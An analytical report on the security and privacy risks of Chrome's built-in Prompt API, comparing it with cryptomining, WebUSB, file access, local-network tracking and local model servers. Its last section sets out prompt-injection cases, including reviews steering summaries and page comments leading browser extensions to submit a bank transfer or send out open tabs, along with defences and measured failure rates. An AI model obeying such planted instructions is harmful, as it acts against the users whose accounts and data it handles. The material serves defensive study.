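Chrome replaces a removed advertisement with a grey box that reads "Ad removed". Resources used by frames inside an advertisement count towards its limits, according to Chrome for Developers' *Understand Chrome's Heavy Ad Interventions*. Google set the limits to catch the most extreme cases. When the Chromium Blog announced them in May 2020, 0.3% of advertisements exceeded them, but those accounted for 27% of the data and 28% of the processor time that all advertisements used. Chrome for Developers' *Handling Heavy Ad Interventions* mentions cryptocurrency miners as the malicious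 extreme, alongside genuine advertisements with bugs. The limits don't apply to a site that mines for its own benefit.

Browser extensions with blocklists were the main defence against those sites. Musch and colleagues tested three lists against the 2,506 sites they had found. The best recognised 56% of them and the other two about 42% each. One of these lists missed 82% of the miners that Rüth and colleagues found on popular sites. Many site owners avoided the lists by copying the script to their own server.

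None of these limits fits the Prompt API well. The limits on advertisements and background tabs apply to the page's own code, but the built-in model runs outside the page. The page only waits while the model works, so Chrome would probably count very little processor time against it. There is no mining script to block, because the model comes from the browser maker, but a blocklist could still include the servers of a company known to send prompts to other people's browsers. Advertisements are the best covered, because Permissions Policy already prevents frames from other origins from using the model unless the site allows it.

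### The TAG's warning about other people's prompts

In early August 2025, a TAG member warned that sites could abuse the Prompt API for mining, according to the group's minutes. Two weeks later, Martin asked why users should be expected to provide the computing power, and called this a major concern. Jeffrey thought Google would be able to find an argument for expecting this but hadn't yet made one.

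In its review, published on 26 August, W3C TAG warned that sites could exploit visitors' computers at scale by "answering other people's prompts on a user's device without the user knowing". For example, a chatbot company could pay recipes.example to generate the chatbot's replies on its visitors' laptops. TAG also complained that the proposal had no safeguards against background use that could drain the battery, as mining had done.

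Denicola replied "This is false" to the complaint about safeguards and linked to the Writing Assistance draft's section on shared resources, which also applies to the Prompt API. Denicola didn't address the warning about other people's prompts. The TAG withdrew the whole review the next day because of its other errors.

Denicola was right that the draft covers background use. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's rule against interference between pages applies to background tabs, and also to a page that ties up the graphics processor by submitting one large input after another. But the draft leaves the method to browser makers, and its suggestions would have mixed effects on a page that answered strangers' prompts:

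| Measure | Strength in the draft | Effect on a page answering strangers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent excessive interference between pages | Should | Little, if no other page needs the model |
| Queue requests | Suggestion | Delays the page only when others are waiting |
| Limit the rate of requests | Suggestion | Caps the amount of work |
| Detect abuse | Suggestion | Depends on what the browser counts as abuse |
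| Treat background pages differently | Suggestion | Could limit the work once the visitor switches tabs |
| Make requests fail | May, if necessary to prevent interference | Stops the work |

The section Google had cited protects pages from one another. If recipes.example is the only page using the model, it can keep the model busy for as long as the visitor stays without interfering with any other page. In November 2025, in the fuller TAG review that replaced the first, Cáceres wrote that the section was about interference "rather than taking value from the user by running computations on their device". Permissions Policy wouldn't be enough either, because the site itself might be the abuser, or might give access to an advertiser it shouldn't trust.

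The TAG couldn't decide whether sites should be allowed to use visitors' computers in this way. It thought it inappropriate for a wealthy site to shift its computing costs to people who already support it by watching advertisements, but acceptable for a hobby site with no income. A browser can't tell these sites apart, but it could limit how much computing power any site may use and show users how much each site has used, so they could decide whether a site was worth it. The TAG asked Google how users could push back against abuse, but cited no site that had used the Prompt API this way.

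### Is a prompt worth as much as a hash?

Mining suited anonymous visitors' computers unusually well. A correct guess was worth the same whoever made it, there was always a buyer, and Coinhive could check a guess with a single calculation. A language model's answer is valuable only to someone who wants that particular answer, and checking a summary takes more work than checking a hash. The visitor may also close the page before the model finishes. A company that sent its customers' prompts to strangers' laptops would expose those prompts to anyone who inspected the page. And it wouldn't pay more for Gemini Nano's answers than for those of a hosted model of similar quality.

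This makes an open market like Coinhive's less likely for prompts than for hashes. A site can more easily profit by using the model for its own work, such as sorting its product reviews or labelling its photographs, while a visitor reads something unrelated. The site then needs no buyer and doesn't have to pay a cloud service to run those prompts. Google wants sites to run prompts on the visitor's device when this serves the visitor, and a browser could not easily distinguish those prompts from ones that serve only the site.

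The measurements of mining don't show how heavily a language model would load visitors' devices. A miner ran continuously on the main processor, whereas a language model works in bursts and often runs on the graphics processor. A single summary is therefore likely to use far less computing power than several minutes of mining, but a page that sent prompts without a pause could keep the hardware about as busy as a miner did.

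Pages could already take visitors' computing power without the Prompt API. In 2018 miners could use only the main processor, but WebGPU now also gives pages access to the graphics processor. Cáceres acknowledged that existing features already let sites shift computing costs to visitors, and suggested that the Prompt API proposal could simply refer to those features' protections. This is a fair argument against singling out the Prompt API, though those protections hadn't been enough to stop mining.

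The built-in model does remove one practical obstacle, which is that a page with its own model has to deliver it first. A model as large as Chrome's, at 4.27 GB, would take almost six minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Visitors to the mining sites that Musch and colleagues studied stayed for about three minutes on average. With the built-in model, a page can start work almost at once. Bogadi presented the saved bandwidth and ease of use as advantages for developers, but both would also help a site that wanted to exploit its visitors.

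Sites would have more incentive for abuse if the browser sent prompts to a cloud service, because the speed of the visitor's computer would no longer limit how much computing power a site could use. Grant (2025) told the TAG that Chrome and Edge used only models on the device, but that the interface also allows cloud models. Cáceres pointed out that cloud models often come with a paid subscription, so a site might use up an allowance the visitor had bought, as a hidden form of payment. The TAG wanted users to control how much of their allowance each site could use.

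### Disk space and the automatic download

A model also takes up disk space and bandwidth before anyone sends it a prompt. Pages might be able to use more of both by calling create() repeatedly with different options, each of which could need its own download. The Writing Assistance draft advises browsers that are short of space to weigh how useful the models are against the space they take up. If a browser deletes a model while a site is using it, the site's requests should fail with an error.

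Cáceres wanted browsers to ask visitors before downloading a model, and to tell them its size and how much space would remain afterwards. Most people would understand this prompt, unlike the ones requesting permission to use a model. Cáceres argued that a site cannot judge whether a visitor is travelling, has a limited data plan or is short of space.

Updates could use more data than the first download. The TAG worried that browsers might replace models monthly or even weekly. If each update replaced all 4.27 GB, monthly updates would use about 51 GB a year and weekly updates about 222 GB.

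In 2026 the dispute shifted to downloads that no website had requested. According to TrendAI, Chrome installs the model on qualifying desktop computers without asking. The draft's section on disk space covers downloads that pages trigger, and its requirement for user interaction applies only when a page calls create(), so neither prevents Chrome from downloading the model on its own. Chrome removes an advertisement that uses more than 4 MB of data, and the model is about a thousand times that size. The comparison is a little unfair, because advertisements use data on every visit, whereas all sites share one copy of the model. But people who never visit a site that uses the model get no benefit from the Prompt API, even though the model takes up space on their disks.

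Google's requirements limit the harm the download can do. The connection must be unmetered, which should spare people who pay for data by the gigabyte. According to Google's help page for ordinary users, the computer must have at least 20 GB of free space, so the model takes up no more than about a fifth of it. To save disk space on the computers it manages, an organisation needs the policy GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, which also stops Chrome's own features from using the model. The policy BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled doesn't stop the download.

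## What happened when websites could reach devices and programs on the user's machine?

Mining used only the computing power that browsers already gave every page. Other features let pages reach things outside the browser, such as musical instruments, USB devices and the user's files. Pages could also send requests to other programs on the same computer, including the local model servers that some people use instead of a built-in model.

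### Choosing a device from a list

WebUSB lets a page communicate directly with a USB device. A school's website could use it to program a small robot without anyone installing software. Chrome turned the feature on for all websites in version 61, in September 2017.

A page must describe the kind of USB device it wants, and Chrome then opens a device chooser, a window listing the connected devices that match. The user selects one and clicks "Connect". Web Bluetooth has a similar chooser for nearby wireless devices.

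This gives away less than answering yes to a general question. The site can use the robot but not the printer, and doesn't learn that the printer exists. Someone who doesn't own a robot has nothing to select. The user also sees the name of the device, which is easier to judge than a description of a technology.

### Security keys

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that confirms a login. It protects people from phishing because the browser checks which site is requesting the confirmation. If a fake bank page requests a confirmation meant for the real bank, the browser rejects it. The key can't make this check itself, so it relies on the browser.

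In a February 2018 conference talk, *Oh No, Where's FIDO?*, Vervier and Orrù showed that a page using WebUSB could reach one model of key, the YubiKey NEO, without going through the browser's check. The manufacturer's *Security advisory YSA-2018-02* (Yubico, 2018) reports that its researchers then bypassed the check on Windows and Mac with every key they tested, including other companies' keys. WebUSB's designers had wrongly assumed that every operating system would keep exclusive control of sensitive devices.

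On 6 March, five days after Yubico first contacted it about the wider problem, Google switched off WebUSB remotely in existing copies of Chrome. It turned the feature back on a day later with a list of blocked security keys. Chrome 67, released at the end of May, also blocked whole classes of device, including smart cards, storage drives, audio and video equipment, and the class that covers most security keys.

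For the attack to work, the victim had to select the key, click "Connect" and then touch the key. But someone who believes they are logging in to their bank expects to use their key, so the chooser may even have made the request look normal. Google fixed this by removing these devices from the list. Users could still choose among devices that were reasonably safe to share, but no longer had to recognise the dangerous ones.

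Vervier (2018) wrote after the talk that there had been no specific bug to report beforehand, because security experts already widely considered WebUSB a bad idea. Yubico treated the issue as a vulnerability in Chrome. WebUSB worked as designed, but the design relied on a false assumption about operating systems.

A WebUSB permission covers one site and one device, but Yubico warned that it lasted until the user revoked it in Chrome's settings. At the time, organisations could not turn WebUSB off on the computers they managed, whereas they can turn off the Prompt API.

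### Musical instruments

Web MIDI connects pages to electronic instruments, so a piano-lesson site can check which notes a student plays. Chromium's *Web MIDI* records that Chrome turned it on by default in version 43, in 2015. Any page could then use ordinary MIDI messages without the user's permission. Chrome asked for permission only for "system exclusive" messages, which can reprogram an instrument.

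In a January 2019 notice to Chromium's developers, Toyoshima (2019) announced a plan to ask for permission in both cases because of security concerns. Chrome did not start doing so until version 124, in 2024. According to Google, the W3C's audio group had asked that all uses of MIDI require explicit permission. Firefox already required it.

Chrome's new prompt covers both kinds of message. Google's *Give sites permission to MIDI devices in Chrome* warns that a site with this permission may be able to update an instrument's firmware, its built-in software. MIDI has no chooser, so the permission covers all connected instruments. A student who wants a site to listen to their piano therefore also has to trust it not to tamper with the firmware of any instrument they have connected.

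Firefox now asks fewer people for permission to use MIDI devices, because it automatically refuses a site's request when no device is connected. In *Deny MIDI access if there are no MIDI devices connected*, its developers reported that only about 3% of people using the test version on Windows and Mac had a MIDI device. Firefox waits a random amount of time before refusing, which makes it harder for the site to tell an automatic refusal from a user's.

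### Files and ransomware

The File System Access API lets a page read and change files on the user's disk, so an online editor can save a document where the user keeps it. Chrome added it on desktop computers in version 86 and on Android in version 132. The user picks a file or folder, and Chrome asks separately about reading and writing. Permission for a folder covers everything in its subfolders and lasts until the user closes all the site's tabs.

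A site with permission to write to a folder could encrypt its contents and demand money for the key, as ransomware does. The feature's specification mentions this risk, and Chrome refuses access to some locations, such as system folders and the top level of the user's home folder. In *RøB* (2023), Oz, Aris and colleagues tested how much these restrictions help. They built a demonstration page, which they didn't release, and tried it on their own Windows, Linux and macOS computers.

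| Location | Could the page encrypt files there? |
|---|---|
| Pictures, Videos, Music | Yes, the whole folder |
| Documents, Desktop, Downloads | Only in subfolders |
| External drives and shared network folders | Yes |
| Folders synchronised with a cloud service | Yes, but three of the five services kept earlier versions |
| System folders | No |

None of the five antivirus programs they tried detected the page, probably because the encryption ran inside the browser, which antivirus software trusts. Apple's iCloud and Box's individual plan kept no earlier versions of the files to restore.

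The team also tried to detect ransomware by how it changes files. Encryption makes a file's contents look random but barely alters its size, whereas ordinary editing tends to change the size but not how random the contents look. A classifier using these two signs was about 99% accurate, but when they disguised the encryption to resemble ordinary editing, it missed 454 of 500 encrypted files. The team also designed clearer permission prompts with explicit warnings about data loss.

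Google's developers told the team that the documentation had played down the risk, and agreed to improve the documentation. Other browser makers had already rejected the feature. Mozilla labelled the feature harmful because it doubted that users could give meaningful consent, and Brave called it a privacy risk. Safari supports only a private storage area, separate from the user's files.

The restrictions on folders had changed little by 2026. In *Browser-Only Ransomware*, Bukhteyev (2026), a researcher at the security company Check Point, found that Chrome still let users give sites access to their entire Pictures folder on Windows and their main camera folder on Android. Bukhteyev came across the idea of browser-only ransomware in a malicious program that an AI model had apparently written. The program didn't work properly, and Check Point had seen no real attacks of this kind.

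With a picker, the amount of data at risk therefore depends on what the user picks. It could be a single letter or, if the user picks the Pictures folder, every photograph they own.

### Why a model gives the user nothing to pick

Chrome gives every site the same built-in model, so a chooser would list only one entry and amount to a yes-or-no question. Adding more models wouldn't help much, because users would choose which model answers the site's prompts but not what the prompts ask for. That choice would restrict the site much less than choosing a USB thermometer, which can only report temperatures, because a model will attempt almost any task described in words.

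Users might instead pick the material the model works on, such as one photograph to caption. File choosers already work like this, and they protect the photographs that the user doesn't select. But once the page has a photograph, the user can't control what the page asks the model about it. Picking the material also doesn't limit how long the site uses the computer's processor.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a device is probably a single task. A site that could only summarise would be limited in much the same way as a site that could only use the robot, but Chrome doesn't restrict any site to the Summarizer.

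### Requests to the user's own computer

Programs on a computer often communicate through local network addresses. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost or the loopback address, always means "this computer", and a port number identifies the program. Web pages can also send requests to this address, and for many years browsers let them do so without asking the user.

Some websites have good reasons to reach programs on the user's computer. The login company Okta contacts its own app this way, and some fraud-detection services check for signs that someone is controlling the computer remotely. But *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) also lists a series of security failures. In one, Zoom's Mac program ran a local server that let a website run code on the computer.

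Under browsers' cross-origin rules, known as CORS, a page can read another server's reply only if that server allows it. These rules protect a local program from a hostile website, but they don't protect the user when one company owns both the website's code and the program and has designed them to exchange data.

Vlummens and colleagues discovered that web scripts from Meta and the Russian company Yandex were communicating with the companies' apps on Android phones, and disclosed this on 3 June 2025. Other sites embed these scripts to measure their visitors and advertising. When someone opened such a site, the script connected to the company's app on the same phone through a local port. Meta's script sent the Facebook or Instagram app an identifier from the browser, which the app forwarded to Meta. Yandex's apps sent its script identifiers from the phone. Both companies could then link a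 visit in the browser to a person's account or phone.

This worked even if the person deleted their cookies, used private browsing or connected through a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The team visited the 100,000 most popular sites in April 2025 with a crawler that imitated an Android phone. Its results from the United States, together with dates from archived web pages, were as follows:

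| | Meta | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | September 2024 | February 2017 |
| Ended | 3 June 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| Sites whose pages contacted local ports | About 17,200 | About 1,300 |
| Share of those sites that did so without cookie consent | 78.2% | 83.5% |

These are probably underestimates, because the crawler visited only the front page of each site. The team found no public documentation of the practice from either company. Some web developers noticed the strange requests in 2024 and asked about them on Meta's forum, but got no answer. Yandex's apps waited about three days before listening, which made the practice hard to spot in ordinary app tests.

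Both companies stopped on the day of the disclosure. The researchers had alerted browser makers beforehand, and in May Chrome's engineers announced that they would disable the technique Meta was using. A few weeks later Meta's script switched to a related technique. Chrome also blocked the ports involved, and DuckDuckGo's browser extended its list of blocked trackers. These measures worked against known behaviour, but a company could get around them by changing its ports or web addresses, and Yandex's apps already fetched their port numbers from a server. To prevent such workarounds, browser makers needed a rule that covered every local address.

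### The Local Network Access permission

Chrome's developers had been working on such a rule before the disclosure. Under their earlier design, Private Network Access, the browser would first check with a device, such as a printer or router, that it accepted requests from websites. The replacement, Local Network Access, asks the user for permission instead. In *Intent to Ship: Local network access restrictions*, Thompson (2025) explained that it was meant to protect devices such as routers from forged requests and to stop sites from using local requests to fingerprint the user's network.

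MDN's *Local network access* explains that the browser sorts addresses into three groups: public addresses on the internet, local ones on the home or office network, and loopback ones on the computer itself. The browser asks the user for permission when a public site tries to contact a local or loopback address, or when a local site tries to contact a loopback address. It checks the address the request goes to, so a site can't avoid the prompt by using a domain name that points to the user's computer, as Yandex's script did.

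Only secure contexts can ask for the permission, and requests from other pages fail. Frames from other origins have no access unless the outer page delegates it through Permissions Policy. If it does, the browser asks on behalf of the outer page and records the user's answer for that page's origin. An advertisement on a newspaper's site could therefore benefit from readers' trust in the newspaper, but only if the newspaper delegated access to it.

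Google planned the permission for Chrome 141 but postponed it because of a bug affecting the login pages of some public Wi-Fi networks. It arrived in Chrome 142 on 28 October 2025, for desktop and Android, with several exceptions:

- **Typed addresses and links.** Users can still open their router's settings page without a prompt.
- **Local files.** Chrome treats a web page saved on the disk like one from the computer itself.
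- **Apps that display web pages.** Android's WebView, the component that many apps use for this, grants the permission automatically.
- **Managed computers.** An organisation can allow or block chosen sites in advance.
- **Older sites.** Sites that don't yet use HTTPS can register for a temporary exemption, which Google later proposed to extend to Chrome 152.

The first version of the permission also left out some types of connection, including WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls. Meta's script had used WebRTC, so that version would not have stopped it. Chrome's developers have since proposed extending the permission to WebSockets and WebTransport, two other types of connection, and MDN now lists all three as covered. Vlummens and colleagues found more ways around the permission and reported them to browser makers, but saw no sign that anyone was using them.

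The wording of the prompt was also a problem. Until version 144, Chrome asked whether a site could look for and connect to any device on the local network. Okta's software only contacted a program on the same computer, so Okta had to explain to customers in *Chrome device permissions* that it wasn't looking for or connecting to other devices. Chao (2026), also writing for the Chrome team, announced that Chrome would split the permission into one for the network and one for the computer itself. For the second, Chrome now asks about access to "other apps and services on this device", which is clearer but still doesn't identify the app.

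Other browsers are adding similar restrictions. Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025) reports the same prompt in Edge from version 143. Firefox 149 turned on the restrictions for people using its strictest tracking protection, according to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual release to everyone else on desktop in versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow. Version 153 came out in July 2026, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that the next version extended the restrictions to WebSockets. Safari is further behind. A WebKit task that Gower (2026) opened that month was still adding the basic check, with a placeholder permission that worked only in tests.

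### What this means for local model servers

Ollama normally listens only on the loopback address, so other computers can't reach it. It also checks the origin of requests from web pages. By default it accepts requests from pages served by the computer itself, at addresses such as 127.0.0.1, and refuses those from public sites such as recipes.example. The owner can allow other origins, for example to use a chat website with their own model, or allow every site.

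An origin check can fail if the browser misidentifies where a page's requests are going. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a hostile site changes the network address behind its own domain name so that the name points to the visitor's computer. The browser then treats a program on that computer as part of the hostile site and lets the page read the program's replies.

In 2024 the security company NCC Group disclosed that Ollama was vulnerable to this. A website could use all of Ollama's commands to chat with the owner's models, delete them or overload the computer. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29 by checking which host name each request was meant for. NCC Group did not report any attacks on Ollama's users.

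Vlummens and colleagues mention a similar critical flaw in a related tool, MCP Inspector, which Anthropic makes for testing the connections between AI models and other software. The program accepted local requests without checking who had sent them, so an attacker could run code on a developer's computer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by requiring a secret token and checking where requests came from. The developers of both programs had relied too much on the assumption that only the computer's owner could reach a local address.

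Local Network Access adds a second barrier in front of all such programs, including those with unfixed flaws. Because the browser checks the address it actually connects to, the permission should also help against DNS rebinding. It can't help in browsers that don't have it yet, or against other software on the computer.

The permission also grants much broader access than a device chooser does. A user who wants a chat website to reach Ollama has to let the site contact every program that is listening on the computer, and each program must then protect itself. A chooser that listed these programs by name would be safer, but it would be harder to build than a USB chooser, because USB devices identify themselves to the computer and a port number doesn't show which program is using it.

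### Local model server or built-in model?

Chrome now protects a local model server from websites more strictly than its own model, at least when it comes to asking the user:

| | Local model server such as Ollama | Built-in model in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Public sites that can use it by default | None | Any site with HTTPS |
| Does the browser ask the user? | Yes, for each site | No |
| Can the user revoke one site's access? | Yes | No |
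| Frames from other origins | Blocked unless the page delegates access | Blocked unless the page delegates access |
| What a site with access can do | Whatever the server's commands allow, which may include deleting models | Send prompts in its own sessions |
| Who has to fix security flaws | The server's developers, and then the owner has to update | Google, through Chrome's updates |

Some of this difference is justified. Google built the Prompt API for untrusted pages, with separate sessions and no command for deleting the model. Ollama's commands are for the computer's owner, who may want to manage models as well as use them. A site that gets past Ollama's checks can therefore do more damage than one that uses the Prompt API as intended. A local server also can't be expected to keep two websites' data apart as carefully as a browser does.

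But the two models are equally useful to a site that wants free computing power or a way to analyse what a visitor types. Recipes.example would need the owner's cooperation and a permission before it could use Ollama for this, but it could use Gemini Nano without either. Chrome could give the built-in model per-site permissions like those it now keeps for local addresses, even if it allowed access by default.

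## Can access controls stop untrusted text from steering the model?

Per-site permissions would let users decide which websites can use the built-in model, but not whose text goes into the prompt. A trusted site may paste a stranger's comment into its prompt, and the comment may contain instructions. If the model follows them, the stranger has steered it without having access to it, which is called prompt injection.

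Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A developer writes an instruction *p*, and the program appends some data *d*. The model F then computes F(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ joins the two texts in order. If *d* contains an instruction, the model may carry it out instead of *p* or as well as *p*. Pages can label their messages to the built-in model "system" or "user", but labels don't solve the problem, because language models treat instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, as Chrome for Developers (2026) warns in its security guidance.

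### Who writes the prompt?

In its withdrawn review of August 2025, the W3C TAG listed prompt injection among the threats that the Prompt API proposal didn't clearly address. Denicola replied for Google that it was not a concern because "the prompts are supplied directly by the developer" and the API gives users and outside content no way to insert prompts into a developer's session. The TAG's members hadn't agreed about this. Earlier that month one of them, Ehsan, had asked whether a malicious page could display an item containing a malicious prompt, and mentioned research papers with hidden requests for AI reviewers to praise them. Marcos thought this was a wider problem for society and wasn't sure it had to do with the Prompt API.

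Whether Denicola was right depends on where the text in the prompt comes from. Suppose recipes.example asks the model to shorten a recipe that its own cook wrote. The site controls everything the model reads, and its code receives the output. A dishonest site could make the model produce something misleading, but it could just as easily publish misleading text without a model, so Denicola was right about this case. The same is mostly true of a chat box on the site, since visitors who type their own questions can mislead only themselves, unless someone has persuaded them to paste in text they haven't read.

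Suppose the site asks the model to summarise 40 readers' reviews of an apple pie, and one reviewer has added a line telling the model to recommend a certain brand of pan. The developer's code still sends the prompt, but a stranger wrote part of it. The site publishes the summary under its own name, so readers believe it. Denicola's reply describes the API correctly but fails here, because the reviewer doesn't need a way into the session when the developer's code delivers the review. This is not an unusual use of the feature. When the TAG discussed the proposal in May 2025, a participant named Christian defended it partly because sites could use it to judge the sentiment of texts or extract information from emails.

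Finally, suppose the user has installed an extension that reads every page they open, asks the model what to do next, and can then click buttons and fill in forms. Anyone who can write on a page, even in a comment, supplies part of the model's input. The extension acts on the output and can do so on other sites where the user is logged in. The extension's developer wrote the opening instruction but not the page, so Denicola's reply fails again.

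| | Site's own recipe | Readers' reviews | Extension reading a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input? | The site | The site and every reviewer | The extension's developer, the user and anyone who can write on the page |
| Who trusts the output? | The site | The site and its readers | The extension, which acts on it |
| What can an injection harm? | Nothing the site couldn't harm anyway | Readers and the site's reputation | The user's accounts and data on other sites |
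| Does Denicola's reply hold? | Yes | No | No |

The browser's access controls can't distinguish these situations. The recipe site and the extension are both allowed to use the model, so both pass the checks on origin, secure context and Permissions Policy.

### Chromium's rule about input and output

Chromium's security guidelines for large models are stricter than Denicola's view. They require developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. Under this rule, recipes.example must treat the whole summary as if the hostile reviewer had written it, including the sentences about the other 39 reviews.

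Most injections fail, so the rule overstates what a typical attacker achieves. It is still a sensible basis for design, because attackers can keep rewording an injection until it works.

The guidelines conclude that nobody can use a model to sanitise untrusted text, meaning to make it safe. If the site asks the model to remove hidden instructions from a review, or to say whether the review is safe, the review is still part of the input, so the review's author may control the cleaned text or the verdict.

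A separate check can still catch some attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models both as detectors of injections and as agents carrying out a task on the same pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. Models evidently don't use this ability while carrying out another task, so asking them to check the page first would help, but it would also produce many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model in the test, flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. A small detector trained for the purpose flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the format of the page. Such a detector is a useful filter, but under Chromium's rule a developer can't treat what it lets through as safe.

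Under Chromium's guidelines, developers can either parse output in a sandbox or restrict it to simple types such as a list of numbers. The guidelines also call for showing people clearly when a model has produced a text, telling them where its inputs came from, and letting them review anything written on their behalf before it goes to someone else. These guidelines are for people building Chrome, and the Prompt API doesn't require websites to follow them.

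### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem called cross-site scripting, in which a site displays a stranger's text carelessly and the browser runs part of it as code. A reviewer on recipes.example could use this to run code in other readers' browsers, where it would have all the site's access, like any other script on the page.

Sites can reliably defend against cross-site scripting because HTML has an exact grammar. Software can replace the few characters that could begin a piece of code, and the browser then displays them as ordinary text. Prompt injection has no equivalent defence. Lan and Kaul (2026) explain in *The Cognitive Firewall* that cross-site scripting exploits rigid syntax, whereas prompt injection exploits ambiguous meaning. Sites can't remove every instruction from the text either, because some legitimate content, such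 as a recipe, consists mainly of instructions.

The two attacks can also combine. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to another part of the program that trusts its output, rather than creating the underlying weakness itself. In one documented case, the chat page of the AI company DeepSeek displayed the model's reply as live HTML, so a crafted prompt could lead to code running in the user's session. The established defence, displaying the reply as plain text, works here because it applies to the output.

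If recipes.example does this, the hostile reviewer can mislead readers but can't run code in their browsers. Prompt injection is milder than cross-site scripting in this respect, because an injected instruction gets only the powers the developer has attached to the model's reply, while injected code automatically gets all the site's powers.

### What a fixed format prevents

A page can narrow the reply further by attaching a schema that allows, for example, only "true" or "false". The TAG's review called structured output unreliable. Denicola answered that the Prompt API requires browsers to support it, but Martin, a TAG member, had noted that smaller models sometimes don't follow the requested structure.

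A model's output can break the required format when the developer only describes that format in the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes constrained decoding as the main alternative. At each step, software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. Implementations differ considerably in which schema features they support.

Jacob and colleagues built a defence that restricts what a model can output after it reads untrusted text. This quarantined model can't take any action itself. It reports to a privileged model, which takes the actions but never sees the text. The reports can include only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a command.

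One test of this approach used a shopping agent that has to consider product reviews. The quarantined model read each review separately and scored it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The agent then used the median of each score. If eight honest reviews get support scores of 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9, and a hostile one gets 0, the median is still 8. The success rate of injections fell to zero in this test and in two others, in which agents scheduled meetings and fixed software bugs.

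Reading the reviews separately matters as much as the format. If recipes.example put all nine reviews into one prompt and asked for a single score, the reply would still be a number from 0 to 10, but under Chromium's rule the hostile reviewer could choose that number.

A schema can't ensure that a value is true, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false or misleading information from the attacks they defend against. The protection also disappears if the schema includes a free-text field, such as a summary.

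An experiment with notices to pilots, called NOTAMs, shows both limits. Each notice gives the same information in a code and in free text. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, added text that contradicted the code, such as a claim that a closed runway had reopened early. Seven models had to rate the danger green, yellow or red and return a summary and some other fields. Without defences, all seven passed on planted content, in 6% to 40% of the attacked cases, and understated the danger more often than on clean notices.

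Brooker then told the models that the free text could never override the code. On attacks written after this rule was final, the five commercial models no longer passed on planted content or understated the danger. However, the rule also led two of them to raise flags on 18% and 57% of the clean notices. The two open-weight models remained partly vulnerable. Ordinary software that read the code and set a minimum danger level cut their understated verdicts to 0 and 2 out of 40. Each result comes from a single run, but the minimum level is the most promising part for small models because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists. It needs a trustworthy second source, though, which readers' reviews lack.

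### What the Summarizer must refuse to do

The Summarizer restricts the task, whereas a schema restricts the form of the answer. In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, the strict ban on obeying instructions covers only the background that a page supplies. For the text being summarised, such as a stranger's review, the draft only asks browser makers to do their utmost to keep the model from obeying instructions, without prescribing a method. It also lets a browser withhold a summary that it detects as harmful, inaccurate or nonsensical, and give the page an error instead.

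Even a browser that followed these rules perfectly could still pass on false information. If a reviewer falsely claims that the pie made ten people ill, an accurate summary of the review will repeat the claim.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested how often ordinary language models stop summarising a page when it contains an instruction to stop. It took 100 injections from real web pages, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. Models with up to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) followed the injection in 4.2% of trials. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6%.

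Small models did worst on plain text, where they followed 8.0% of the injections. Most of the injections were in parts of a page that people can't see, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. A site that passes only the words of a review to the built-in model uses this riskier format. With full HTML, only 1.1% of injections worked across all 13 models, but about a fifth of the trials ended in an error because the pages were too long, so it isn't clearly an improvement.

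The same study found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, often to deter AI crawlers. Another 17.6% came from third-party material such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% from users' comments and posts. The search used known phrases, so it will have missed subtler attempts.

### How vulnerable are small models?

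None of these studies measured the resistance of Gemini Nano, whose original versions had 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Results for other small models vary so much that they give little guidance:

- *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tried 94 prompts on ten small open models. Four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters failed on 31% to 71% of the prompts, while six with 3 to 7 billion didn't fail on any.
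- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) put injections into technical documents. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed 84% to 90% of them, compared with 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.
- *INFUSE* (2026) tested models as agents. One with 4 billion parameters followed 10.4% of injections, fewer than Google's commercial Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9%.

A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0% in the first of these tests and 84% in the second. The two teams may have used different versions, but differences in how they worded the attacks and counted successes probably matter more. Small models are often easier to steer, but a developer can't infer a failure rate from size alone.

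### Extensions that act on what they read

Extensions ask for permission when the user installs them, and some can then read and change pages on every site, so the user has to decide whether to trust the extension's maker. If the extension passes pages to a model and acts on the replies, the user is also trusting everyone who can write on those pages, and permission prompts don't include a warning about this. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider can trick it into misusing its legitimate powers.

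The security company Mint Security built two small extensions with Chrome's built-in model to test whether untrusted text could steer it. Its *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* reports that a comment under a news article caused one extension to submit a transfer on a bank page in another tab. A comment elsewhere caused the other extension to send the contents of the user's open tabs to an outside server. One form of attack failed in all five attempts, while others succeeded in all five.

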